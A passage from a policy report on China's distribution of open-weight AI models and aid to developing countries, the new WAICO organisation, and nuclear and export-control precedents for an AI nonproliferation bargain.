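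| Train a 14-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens | 8.4 × 10^19 FLOP | Under $200 |
| Repeat the largest known Chinese training run | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | About $40 million |
| Repeat a run the size of Grok 4's | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | About $1 billion |

The training costs are for a single successful run and exclude failed experiments, data and salaries. Sixteen chips are only enough to load Kimi K3 and serve a modest number of people, so running it for a whole country would take many more. Even so, most governments could afford to run and adapt a Chinese model, but very few could afford to train one that rivals the best American models.

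In 2025, Sunbird AI, a non-profit in Kampala, released two models for Ugandan languages, both built on Alibaba's Qwen 3. The smaller one has about 14 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 28 gigabytes, which fits on one data-centre chip. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model fits on a good laptop.

Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on about 36 trillion tokens. For a model with 14 billion parameters, that takes 6 × 14 billion × 36 trillion, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost roughly $6 million at the prices assumed above. Sunbird got the trained model for free, then paid for its own additional training at under $200 in chip time per billion tokens. Its total cost must have been a good deal higher, since it also trained a larger model and had to gather text in languages that barely appear online. But a Ugandan non-profit would probably not have been able to raise the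 $6 million to train the original model.

Sunbird can now serve people in languages that the big developers neglect. But the project did little to bring Uganda closer to training a frontier model, because Sunbird didn't have to learn how to keep a training run on 36 trillion tokens from failing.

### How many people use them?

Nobody has a good count of how much developing countries use Chinese AI, but its low price attracts them. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told CNA that Chinese AI products and infrastructure were "at least four to five times cheaper" than American ones, though this is one scholar's estimate for a very mixed set of goods.

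In January 2026 Microsoft, which sells competing services, published one of the few regional figures, estimating that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere. It based this on anonymised data from devices running its own software, adjusted for how many people in each country have such devices or an internet connection. Those adjustments matter a great deal in countries where most people go online by phone. The estimate seems to cover people who use DeepSeek's own app or website, so it would miss a hospital that runs the weights on a private server. It would also count someone in Addis Ababa who chats with DeepSeek for free, although that person gains none of the independence that comes with having the weights.

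Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese models made up about 17 per cent of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, just ahead of American models at about 16 per cent. These figures do at least cover model weights, but they don't show how many of the downloads came from developing countries. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because one company's automated system may fetch the same file a thousand times and a single copy may serve a whole university.

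Both measures suggest that Chinese models are popular, but they don't show that developing countries have built much with them. Many of those countries have more pressing problems than AI. One is internet access, without which a school can make little use of a free model. CNA cites an estimate by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, that only 23 per cent of people in low-income countries were online in 2025, compared with 94 per cent in high-income ones.

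### What is WAICO for?

The Chinese government's most ambitious offer is WAICO. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is meant to promote cooperation and global governance and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

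That is very vague. The RCC, which brings together the communications authorities of former Soviet states, lists more practical functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). WAICO is to harmonise technical standards, make different countries' systems work together and support open-source AI. It also aims to widen access to AI technologies and services. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, adds that WAICO will help members exchange experience and technology, coordinate national strategies, and run joint projects in science and education.

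None of these summaries contains a voting rule, a budget or a promise of computing power. "Access to AI technologies and services" might eventually include time on Chinese chips, but it could equally mean a discount on Alibaba's paid service. Joint education projects suggest courses more than computing hardware.

The voting rule will matter because Beijing says every country should have an equal voice. China could be outvoted if each member has one vote, but if members decide by consensus, as Beijing preferred in 2023, any of them can block a decision. Funding could matter more than either rule. Most members are poor, so China will probably pay a large share of the costs, and it could then discourage projects it disliked without losing a vote.

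The membership is better documented, though the fullest list of the original signatories comes from a car website, in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*. That list matches the partial lists from the RCC and CNA. Eight more countries (Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam) signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

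Of those 37 countries, 13 are in Africa and seven in Southeast Asia. Brazil, Russia, Indonesia and South Africa are the best known. India, Japan, South Korea, France, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are the countries most likely to train frontier models next, but none is among the 37. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 38 founding members by 9 November, so at most one of the six could have joined by then. India and the Emirates have not signed, even though they belong to BRICS with China.

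So most of the countries Beijing has gathered in WAICO would use China's models and have little chance of building rivals to them. Beijing may not have planned this, since India was unlikely to join an AI organisation based in Shanghai and America's allies had obvious reasons to stay away. Wong told CNA that the signatories were no longer content to consume standards "set in San Francisco or Brussels", and that the absence of Western countries reflected a widening split.

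António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, was friendlier to WAICO. He attended the signing and the next day called the organisation a "natural development" of China's 2023 Initiative, as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported. He also said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. That principle would rule out both a two-power arrangement with Washington and an organisation that China ran alone.

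The agreement is a treaty, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026), so signing it is only the first step. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first member to ratify it and would work to get the organisation running. Klerk.ru says 26 November was the date of entry into force, but it is unclear whether this refers to the agreement or only to the Russian decree accepting it. Either way, WAICO has had little time to train anyone.

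### Promised and delivered

China's other offers are easier to picture than WAICO, but most are just as new. This is how they stood in late November 2026.

| Offer | What China promised or proposed | What has publicly happened |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 5,000 places over five years | No count of people trained |
| Cooperation centres | Joint centres with the African Union, ASEAN (the Southeast Asian bloc) and other regional groups | No announced opening |
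| Mazu weather-warning system | Use in 30 countries | No count of new installations |
| Computing access | Part of the state planning agency's eight-point plan | No announced quantity |
| BRICS open-source community and cloud platform | Xi's proposal at the New Delhi summit | No announced launch |
| WAICO | A functioning international organisation | 38 founding members and Chinese ratification |

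Outside observers cannot yet credit China with any particular number of people trained or machines supplied under these schemes. But the gaps in the right-hand column don't prove that China has delivered nothing. Xi made most of these promises in July, and a training course could easily have taken place without a press release in English. Chinese universities and companies were also teaching foreign students about AI long before the promises, though nobody would count those students towards the 5,000.

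Even if China delivered all 5,000 places, the help would be modest. Shared equally among 130 developing countries, they would come to about 38 each, or fewer than eight a year. The ECNS commentary describes the places as "training and seminar opportunities", so some may last only a few days. Eight officials who return from a seminar with a clearer idea of what to buy could be very useful to a small government, but they could not train a large model.

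Mazu could do more good than many more ambitious projects, since a timely flood warning saves lives whether or not people in the country understand the software. But Mazu also leaves the recipient country dependent on whoever maintains it. Sam Daws, an adviser to the AI governance programme at Oxford University's Martin School, told Global Times that such help works best when recipient governments set the priorities and China coordinates with UN agencies. He suggested working with Masakhane, a network of African researchers who work on language technology. That would build on expertise already in Africa, which a standard course in Shanghai might not do.

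Computing power is probably the hardest thing for China to give away. Its own developers are short of it, and Huawei makes only a small fraction of what Nvidia does. The United States can also obstruct such gifts. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules. The following week, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would install 3,000 of Huawei's AI chips for a system that would also use DeepSeek's models. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later. The Malaysian project was commercial, but a government that accepted the same chips as aid would face the same problem.

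### Does free access replace entry?

Free Chinese models may keep the number of frontier developers small without any ban. Roughly speaking, a government has reason to train its own model if

extra value of its own model + insurance against losing foreign models > net cost of building it.

Free Chinese models reduce the extra value of building a domestic model, because the new model has to be better than the free ones. They also raise its net cost, since a local developer will find it hard to sell what Alibaba gives away, and the state must make up the lost revenue. They even reduce the need for a domestic model as insurance against losing access, because nobody can recall a downloaded model.

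On the other hand, the weights make it cheaper for an entrant to build its own model. It can start from them, or ask the Chinese model to write practice problems and mark the answers. It can also distil the Chinese model, as American officials accuse Chinese companies of doing to American ones. An American company can look for suspicious customers and cut them off, but Alibaba can't do this once an Indian company is running Qwen on its own server. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation saves Chinese developers about six and a half months. If that is right, an Indian company might hope to save a similar amount of time by distilling Chinese models.

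Open weights let an entrant reach the level of Chinese models quickly, but they do not help it much beyond that. Starting from the weights produced by the largest known Chinese training run saves about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, only 4 per cent of a run the size of Grok 4's. This comparison is crude, because a good starting model may save more computation than was used to train it, but an entrant that wanted to match the best American models would still need most of the chips for such a run.

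Singapore provides the best evidence that countries use open models instead of developing their own from scratch, although it is a rich country. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, trained its first SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages from scratch in 2023. They were small, with up to seven billion parameters. It built later versions on free models from Meta and Google, and in November 2025 it released one built on Alibaba's Qwen. Training from scratch made less sense as the free models improved. But AI Singapore had already moved away from it by using Meta's and Google's models, so the case is better evidence for the effect of open weights in general than for the effect of China's sharing of its models.

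The United Arab Emirates instead moved from a Chinese base model to one of its own. In September 2025, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen. By the end of the year, it had published a 70-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, which became the basis for the next K2 Think. Qwen's weights helped the university release a reasoning model sooner and didn't deter it from building its own base model. The university probably didn't learn how to build one from Qwen, because it had already trained a model of similar size in 2024.

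India's government wanted from the start both to use Chinese models and to have Indian companies build their own. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 alarmed investors around the world, the Indian technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India would host DeepSeek's models on its own servers. He also invited Indian companies to propose foundation models. R1 may have encouraged him, since it suggested that a good model could be built for less than American companies were spending. In February 2026, Sarvam, one of the companies the government went on to support, released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Both were trained from scratch and were well short of the frontier.

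South Korea was stricter. Its government held a competition to develop a national model and required the teams to build it themselves. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver, the country's largest internet company, partly because Naver's entry used a component with weights from Alibaba's Qwen. The government wanted a model that didn't depend on a foreign supplier, and it was willing to pay to rebuild parts that Alibaba gives away.

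These cases suggest that free models have not deterred governments with a serious prospect of building their own. India, South Korea and the Emirates care a lot about insurance, the one benefit of a national model that a supplier cannot fully provide. But all the examples come from countries that tried to build something. Several finance ministries may have looked at Qwen and quietly dropped their countries' plans, which would leave no record.

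If so, free access mostly discourages countries that would not have reached the frontier anyway. Beijing can be generous to them at little risk of creating rivals. In India, chip prices and the shortage of capital limit the number of frontier developers far more than free models do.

### Why accept the offer?

Governments in developing countries tend to describe China's offer as a chance to get started. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told the Shanghai conference that governance "is not about regulating at the very beginning" (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). He said Mongolia was ready to develop AI with other countries, including China. Mongolia depends heavily on trade with China, so it could hardly exclude China from that work. However, it has not appeared among WAICO's named signatories.

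Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, went further and told the conference that WAICO could become a leading international institution. His country was a founding member, and China was hosting the conference. A year earlier, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, had told a BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries. That is an argument against American dominance, but a critic could apply it to China too.

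Researchers are more worried about dependence. Rachel Adams of the Global Center on AI Governance told CNA that countries could be locked into AI on unequal terms, supplying data, minerals and labour while having little influence over the technology. She sees inequality as becoming injustice when countries have little chance to shape the rules or make a meaningful choice. Wong described a similar pattern of "digital extractivism", in which the profits go to a few American and Chinese companies. He gave the example of poorly paid workers in Kenya and Nigeria who label data used to refine language models.

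Open weights address part of this complaint. A university in Nairobi can keep a Chinese model, change it and later replace it with someone else's, which is more choice than any paid service gives it. Open weights do nothing for the Kenyan who labels data for a few dollars. A government that also adopts Chinese cloud services and chips, and has its staff trained in Shanghai, will find it much harder to switch suppliers than one that only downloaded a model.

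The usual protection against dependence is to have several suppliers, but Wong thinks many developing countries cannot afford this when the Chinese product is so much cheaper. Free models from elsewhere help a little. Latam-GPT, a Latin American model coordinated by Chile's national AI centre, uses Meta's Llama as its base, so the region's best-known joint project does not depend on Chinese weights. But Meta has since moved away from publishing its best models, and a project built on Llama now faces the same uncertainty as one built on Alibaba's models about whether the next version will be openly released.

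China's draft export controls of October made that worry concrete, yet no government in the developing world appears to have criticised them publicly. Three weeks later China still counted 38 founding members of WAICO, so none seems to have left in protest. This silence is weak evidence of approval, because the rules were only a draft and a government hoping for training places had little reason to complain.

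The draft would also have little effect on the models these countries mostly adapt. Sunbird's larger model has 32 billion parameters, about a sixtieth of the two-trillion threshold. A Qwen successor of that size would need a licence only if it ranked in the top ten on some measure or Alibaba had trained it on important data. The draft would have a much greater effect on an Indian company trying to buy Moonshot's training code. India has not joined WAICO, so the company could not expect the easier treatment the Commerce Ministry has promised to members.

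## How has China handled the same conflict over nuclear technology and trade?

China has previously defended other countries' access to a technology in which it held a privileged position. The NPT recognises it as one of five nuclear-weapon states, yet it leads a campaign at the UN against restrictions on technology for peaceful purposes. The nuclear record is long enough to compare what Beijing said with what it later did, which is hardly possible yet for AI.

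### Joining the treaty it had denounced

In the 1960s China denounced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a way of preserving an American and Soviet nuclear monopoly. It said it had built its own bomb to break that monopoly, and it stayed outside the treaty for 24 years.

China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992 as a nuclear-weapon state, because it had tested its first bomb in October 1964, a little over two years before the treaty's cut-off date. It did not have to give up any weapons or limit how many more it built. Joining also kept China from becoming the only nuclear-weapon state outside the treaty, since France had already announced that it would join. China also wanted to repair its foreign relations after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

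The Non-Proliferation Treaty would have given China the same privilege in 1968 as when it eventually joined, so the chance to benefit doesn't fully explain why Beijing stopped objecting to the treaty's inequality. But China lost little by turning the treaty down at first. It already had the bomb, and as a member it would have had to promise not to help other states get one.

The nuclear-weapon states also promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but China has since enlarged its arsenal. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 260 warheads in 2015 and at least 600 at the start of 2025. In October 2026 a General Assembly committee urged the nuclear-weapon states to "fully implement their obligations" to negotiate. According to Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), 150 countries voted for the text and seven,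 including China, voted against. The United States and France abstained. By itself, China's vote is weak evidence that it rejects this obligation, since Japan had drafted the resolution and China may have objected to other parts of it.

### Selling reactors to Pakistan

China's early record as a nuclear supplier was poor. American officials believed it gave Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s. In the mid-1990s a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Washington considered sanctions, and in May 1996 Beijing promised not to help any nuclear facility closed to international inspectors. It issued regulations on nuclear exports the next year. The law firm Steptoe describes China's export controls of that decade, which also covered chemicals and munitions, as focused on nonproliferation and international obligations.

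In 2004 China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose members agree on what nuclear technology to sell and on what conditions. The group is exclusive, because it decides by consensus and any of its 48 members can block a newcomer. Its main condition for sales is that buyers other than the five nuclear-weapon states open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. Pakistan has never signed the NPT and keeps its weapons facilities closed, so it doesn't qualify.

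China has kept selling reactors to Pakistan anyway. When it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), China had already built one reactor at Chashma, in Punjab, and had agreed to build a second. The NSG's rules let a new member honour earlier contracts. Around 2010, news emerged of a third and a fourth, which Beijing said an older agreement with Pakistan covered. American officials disagreed and said China would need an exemption from the group. China didn't get one, but it built both reactors, followed by two much larger ones near Karachi. Those six are now the only power reactors in Pakistan, and construction of a seventh began at the end of 2024.

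Beijing defends its reactor sales to Pakistan by saying that inspectors have access to every reactor it has sold there and that a poor country needs the electricity. Both points are true, but the reactors come with imported fuel, which leaves Pakistan more of its own scarce uranium for weapons. Critics made the same objection in 2008, when the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India, another nuclear-armed state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Beijing can fairly say that Washington also sought an exception for a friendly country.

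Since 2016 China has blocked India's application to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, arguing that a member must first sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Yet it supplies reactors to Pakistan, which has not signed the treaty either. The two positions are formally compatible, because buying a reactor is different from having a vote on who else may buy one. But they also closely match China's interests, since Pakistan is its partner and India is the country whose frontier AI would probably worry it most. China has said nothing in public about keeping India out of frontier AI, but in the nuclear case it has used a general rule to keep India out of a leading group.

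### A right of access at the United Nations

On 24 December 2021 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 76/234, which China had drafted. The resolution is the closest precedent for a Chinese position on AI that combines nonproliferation with a right of access. Zhang (2021) reports in *UN General Assembly panel adopts China's draft arms-control resolution* that China had not put forward an arms-control measure at the UN for 30 years.

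In *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021), the General Assembly reaffirmed that all states must prevent the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It also recognised an "inalienable right of all States" to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, in line with their international obligations. It noted with concern that "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries persisted, and said that universal and non-discriminatory agreements were the best answer to proliferation.

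Much of this comes from the NPT, which gives the right of exchange to its own parties and limits it to nuclear energy. China's version extends the right to all states, which suits Pakistan, a co-sponsor of the resolution that is not a party to the NPT. It also extends the right to technology in general, which makes the text useful in an argument about chips or AI, although it mentions neither.

The General Assembly's requests to governments were modest. It urged them to promote peaceful cooperation and not to keep restrictions that conflicted with obligations they had accepted. It also asked the secretary-general to collect their views, including on which restrictions were undue, and report back. A government that believed its export controls were lawful would not have had to change anything. The preamble contains a much stronger statement, that control arrangements should ensure "no restrictions"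 on peaceful technology that developing countries need for sustainable development. Taken literally, that would rule out almost any limit on civilian AI.

The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 75 to 55 that November, with 43 abstentions, and the full Assembly's final vote was 78 to 53, with 32 abstentions. In both votes, opponents and abstainers together outnumbered supporters, even though developing countries are a large majority of the UN's members. By contrast, China's mild resolution on AI in 2024 passed without a vote.

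The sharpest objections concerned groups like the NSG. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves 60 Texts, Rejects 1*, a summary of the committee's debate, reports that Switzerland's delegate said the planned consultation and report wrongly challenged the legitimacy of export control groups. Britain's delegate, speaking also for France and the United States about a separate resolution on science and technology, said the treaties gave nobody a right to sensitive materials or technologies. He had a point, since a right to take part in exchange does not oblige any particular supplier to sell.

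Several developing countries, including Brazil, India and Argentina, liked the principle but abstained. Brazil supported a right to technology but complained that the text left out other delegations' proposals for balancing it. India praised cooperation for development. Argentina said that groups outside the UN existed because governments had failed to reach agreements inside it. All three have a stake in the present system, since Argentina and Brazil belong to the NSG and India has joined similar groups for missiles, conventional arms and chemical and biological technology.

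Even some of the 78 supporters probably did not share China's complaint about the suppliers. Singapore, for example, voted in favour because it considered the text compatible with existing nonproliferation arrangements and wanted a robust global system of export controls (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021).

### What China asked for next

Governments sent in their views the following spring. The United Nations' *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2022) includes China's reply of 22 April 2022, in which it accused "certain States" of restricting the transfer of technology in AI, semiconductors and other fields. China made this accusation six months before the American chip controls of October 2022 and eighteen months before the Global AI Governance Initiative. Its complaint about access to AI therefore began as part of an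 older argument about nonproliferation and technology.

China's reply was less critical of existing controls than the resolution's opponents had feared. China said the NSG and three similar groups played important roles, and that it drew on their control lists. It also affirmed each country's sovereignty over its own export controls. It objected to governments that extended controls beyond the agreed lists, blacklisted foreign companies unfairly or applied their laws to trade between other countries, a practice it called "long-arm jurisdiction".

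China proposed that the existing groups admit every interested and eligible state, explain any tighter controls and ask non-members for their views. It also wanted governments to explore a universal regime under the General Assembly. This regime would run a voluntary fund for peaceful cooperation and discuss export control rules and lists for all countries. China had its own reason to want wider membership, having applied in 2004 to join the group that controls missile technology and never been admitted. But because the proposal covered only "eligible" states, Beijing could keep objecting to India joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

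The United States answered that China was trying to solve a problem that didn't exist. It said that 1 per cent or less of world trade was subject to export controls and that governments refused only a single-digit percentage of licence applications. But buyers that everyone expects to be refused may not apply, so the refusal rate may understate how much the controls restrict them. Neither figure accounts for how important the goods are. A country could lose its chance to train frontier AI because of controls on a tiny fraction of its imports.

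Australia, which chairs the group for chemical and biological technology, made a better argument. Members of these groups share confidential information about suspicious buyers. If they had to open their discussions to every government, including those seeking weapons, they would share less. Licensing offices would then know less about buyers and might refuse more harmless sales. The same problem would arise with AI, since a government is unlikely to explain to 192 others exactly how a model helps someone make a pathogen.

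No universal regime has followed. The UN General Assembly adopted a successor resolution in December 2022, according to its text, and China submitted a resolution on the subject for the fourth time in autumn 2026. The committee approved it on 31 October, Beijing time, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China had published its own draft controls on AI exports about two weeks earlier. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 4 December. Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun linked it to AI and the widening technology gap between rich and poor countries. He condemned the abuse of export controls and the building of a "technology iron curtain" (科技铁幕).

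Guo said that many countries had voted for the resolution but gave no figures. That November, 79 countries voted for a Russian resolution on access to AI, 57 voted against it and 42 abstained, according to CNews's *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Those numbers are very close to the committee vote on China's text five years earlier. The comparison is rough because Russia is a less popular sponsor than China, but Beijing evidently can't count on the whole developing world in a contested vote on access to technology.

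### The white paper on export controls

Five days after the vote on resolution 76/234, China's State Council Information Office published a white paper, *China's Export Controls* (2021), in which it called export controls a standard international practice. China accepted controls that prevent proliferation but rejected those it considered discriminatory or excessive.

Chambers' *China Export Controls, Sanctions and Customs Supervision (2022)* sums up China's official position as "truly multilateral, fair and non-discriminatory". At the time, China's lists of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, came mainly from international nonproliferation lists. *China's Export Control White Paper and Its Attitude Toward Foreign Sanctions Compliance*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, says Beijing criticised governments for forming "small circles" in the name of multilateralism.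 The firm concluded that China was unlikely to build a large set of unilateral controls like the American one.

That prediction turned out to be wrong, though it was reasonable given the text. The text also gave reason to doubt it. China's State Council Information Office defined export controls to include restrictions on goods, technologies and services that affect "national security and national interests", and almost anything valuable can affect national interests. A year earlier, China's Export Control Law had given the government power to retaliate against any country that abused export controls in ways that harmed China. Beijing could therefore condemn unilateral controls and still impose them, as long as it regarded its own as retaliation.

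### Rare earths as a test

Rare earths are 17 metals used in strong magnets, lasers and electronics. China mines most of the world's supply and refines an even larger share, which gives it the kind of leverage over other countries that the United States has through advanced chips.

On 9 October 2025 China's Commerce Ministry announced new export controls. They extended licensing to more rare earths, refining equipment, and mining and processing technology, according to O Povo's *China suspende controles de exportação sobre terras raras e minerais críticos* (2025). The controls also covered battery materials and industrial diamonds.

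Under the boldest rule, a foreign company making goods in a third country would have needed Beijing's permission to export them if they contained more than 0.1 per cent Chinese rare-earth material, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* describes the threshold as a share of the item's value, so about ten cents' worth in a $100 component would have been enough. The basic American rule for foreign-made goods usually applies only when controlled American content exceeds 25 per cent of the value, though Washington has much stricter rules for advanced chips.

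Beijing also reserved the right to decide case by case on exports used to make advanced chips or to develop AI with potential military uses. It justified the package by citing national security and nonproliferation, saying that foreign companies had passed Chinese rare earths on to military users. That concern was plausible, because missiles and fighter jets contain rare-earth magnets. Officials stressed that the controls were not bans or aimed at any country.

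The controls met one part of China's own test because they applied to every country, but they failed the rest. No international group had agreed on them, and the rule for foreign-made goods was the same kind of long-arm jurisdiction that China had condemned in its 2022 reply. That rule could have hurt the countries Beijing says it is protecting, since a magnet factory in Vietnam would have needed a Chinese licence to supply a motor factory in India.

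China's suspension of its new rare-earth controls makes the official justification for them harder to believe. Ten days before China announced the controls, Washington had extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. Trump responded to the Chinese controls by threatening a 100 per cent tariff. After he met Xi in South Korea at the end of October, each side agreed to suspend its new rules for a year, according to Ekonomim's *Çin'den nadir toprak elementlerinin ihracatına ilişkin yeni karar*. The rules China suspended included a bar on approving exports to foreign military users. A government that believed such exports were a serious danger would be unlikely to suspend the bar in return for a pause in Washington's new restrictions.

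Beijing kept some protection, because it continued the licensing of seven rare earths that it began in April 2025, which lets officials refuse military buyers. It could also say it had only responded in kind to American pressure. But retaliation is a different justification from nonproliferation, and it leaves no obvious role for the rights of third countries. This describes the main measures as of early December 2026.

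| Chinese measure | Countries affected | Present state |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, December 2024 | United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths and related magnets, April 2025 | All | Not part of the suspension |
| Wider controls, including on foreign-made goods, October 2025 | All | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

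On 9 November, Beijing extended its suspension of the October controls by two months while it negotiated a longer trade deal with Washington, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. Later that month, it also extended its suspension of the 2024 ban. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, pointed out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the general licensing requirements for those minerals remain, as does the ban on exports to the American military. The 2024 ban openly discriminated against one country, and many observers saw it as retaliation for Biden's expanded chip controls.

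China has suspended the strictest measures without repealing any of them, and it can bring them back at short notice. Automatic licences for AI exports would give it similar freedom.

### A privilege given up at the World Trade Organization

In trade, China has recently moved the other way. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can declare themselves developing countries and claim special treatment in new agreements, such as smaller tariff cuts, longer deadlines and more freedom to subsidise farmers. American governments had complained for years that the world's largest exporter should not have the same privileges as poor countries such as Malawi.

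On 23 September 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced in New York that China would not seek new special treatment in current or future WTO negotiations. Chinese trade officials immediately said that China was still a developing country, and it kept any special treatment it had under existing agreements. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, welcomed the decision as the result of many years of hard work.

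The concession was real, but China gave up little by making it. China had received fewer of these privileges than most developing countries when it joined in 2001, and the WTO has completed few large agreements since. South Korea and Brazil had made similar promises in 2019, when Trump was threatening to stop treating richer members as developing countries. China had also taken this approach in 2022, when it said it would not use a planned exemption from patent rules on Covid-19 vaccines, which made it easier for the United States to accept the exemption for others.

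The WTO decision is the clearest case here of Beijing changing its conduct as its own position changed. Beijing accepted that a country of China's size should ask for less than a poor one, but it insisted on making that promise itself so that no other government could decide China's status. Who decides that status also matters for AI, because Beijing tells developing countries that it is one of them while telling Washington that it is one of two major powers.

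### Did the principle restrain China?

None of these cases shows China giving up something important because it conflicted with equal access. China joined the NPT as a privileged member, used the treaty to keep India out of the NSG, and wrote rare-earth rules that would have controlled trade between developing countries. When it did change course, there was usually a more ordinary reason. China made its 1996 promise after the United States threatened sanctions, Washington suspended one of its own rules in the 2025 rare-earth deal, and the WTO decision followed years of American complaints.

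The principle may have influenced how China carried out its policies, even when it did not decide them. Beijing sold Pakistan reactors that inspectors can visit and offered a legal excuse for the sales. It applied the October rare-earth rules to everyone and allowed for licences instead of imposing a general ban. A government indifferent to its reputation among developing countries might have skipped these steps. But they could equally be the work of careful lawyers, and no one can observe what China would have done without the principle.

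This suggests that China's claim that all countries have an equal right to develop AI would not by itself stop it from joining an AI agreement that gave it special status. But the nuclear comparison is misleading in some important ways.

The NPT limited nuclear-weapon status to countries that had tested a device by a cutoff date, which had already passed when the treaty opened for signature. This gave China permanent status and excluded India, which first tested a device in 1974. Frontier AI has no such cutoff, and a list of holders based on today's models could be outdated within a year. Rank also mattered less with nuclear weapons. When China joined the treaty, it had a few hundred warheads and the United States had more than ten thousand, but a few hundred were enough to deter an attack. A country with the second-best AI has no similar assurance that its AI is good enough.

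Inspectors can also tell a reactor from a bomb much more easily than anyone can tell a harmless model from a dangerous one. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, and a typical bomb needs about 90 per cent. Inspectors can measure the difference, although the same centrifuges can produce both, which is why governments have argued about Iran's for more than twenty years. With AI, the same model weights may help one chemist design a medicine and another design a poison. Testing can reveal the dangerous ability but can't prove that it is absent.

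China could reconcile access with nonproliferation in Pakistan because nuclear fuel is a physical material that inspectors can count. It could sell reactors, allow inspections and say that the sales were peaceful. A country that receives model weights can copy them in an afternoon and retrain them in private, so Beijing could not give the same assurance about a powerful open model.

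## Which nonproliferation bargains could China accept?

Because model weights are easy to copy, a nonproliferation bargain for AI has to control either who receives the weights of dangerous models or who has the computing power to train them. Governments could try at least four designs: keep dangerous models from non-state actors, set the same training limit for every state, have most states leave frontier development to a few in return for access and aid, or let the states that make advanced chips decide who may buy them.

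The equal-right claim includes demands for freedom from obstruction, help for poorer countries, an equal voice and the sharing of open models, which these designs affect differently. In the 2023 Initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also called for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules for all countries". That phrase would be awkward in treaty talks because a treaty that gave China different rules from India would contradict it, whatever "develop" means.

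### Keeping dangerous models from non-state actors

China has already accepted a nonproliferation rule for weapons that applies equally to all states. In 2004 the UN Security Council, where China has a veto, unanimously adopted resolution 1540, which requires every state, including the nuclear powers, to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. An AI version would oblige every government to stop developers on its territory from supplying models above an agreed level of danger to terrorists or criminals. Developers would have to check their customers and protect model weights from theft, and they could no longer post the most dangerous weights online.

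Beijing could defend this design more easily than any of the others. The rule is the same for everyone, no state gives up training, and the Initiative already calls for joint action against misuse and for managing AI by level of risk. The ban conflicts only with the Initiative's encouragement of open source. The commercial cost would fall mainly on the Chinese companies that publish their weights. In return, Chinese hospitals and power grids would face fewer attackers with strong models.

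Other governments would have to police their own developers, and they would lose their free access to the strongest Chinese weights. A clause letting governments pass weights to each other if the recipient guarded them would reduce this loss. Smaller models, such as those Sunbird adapts for Ugandan languages, would presumably stay below the danger level.

China and the United States would also have to agree on which models are dangerous without showing each other the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests testing models on secure hardware that runs only code both sides have approved. It warns that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a determined state, and that the science of testing models is still young.

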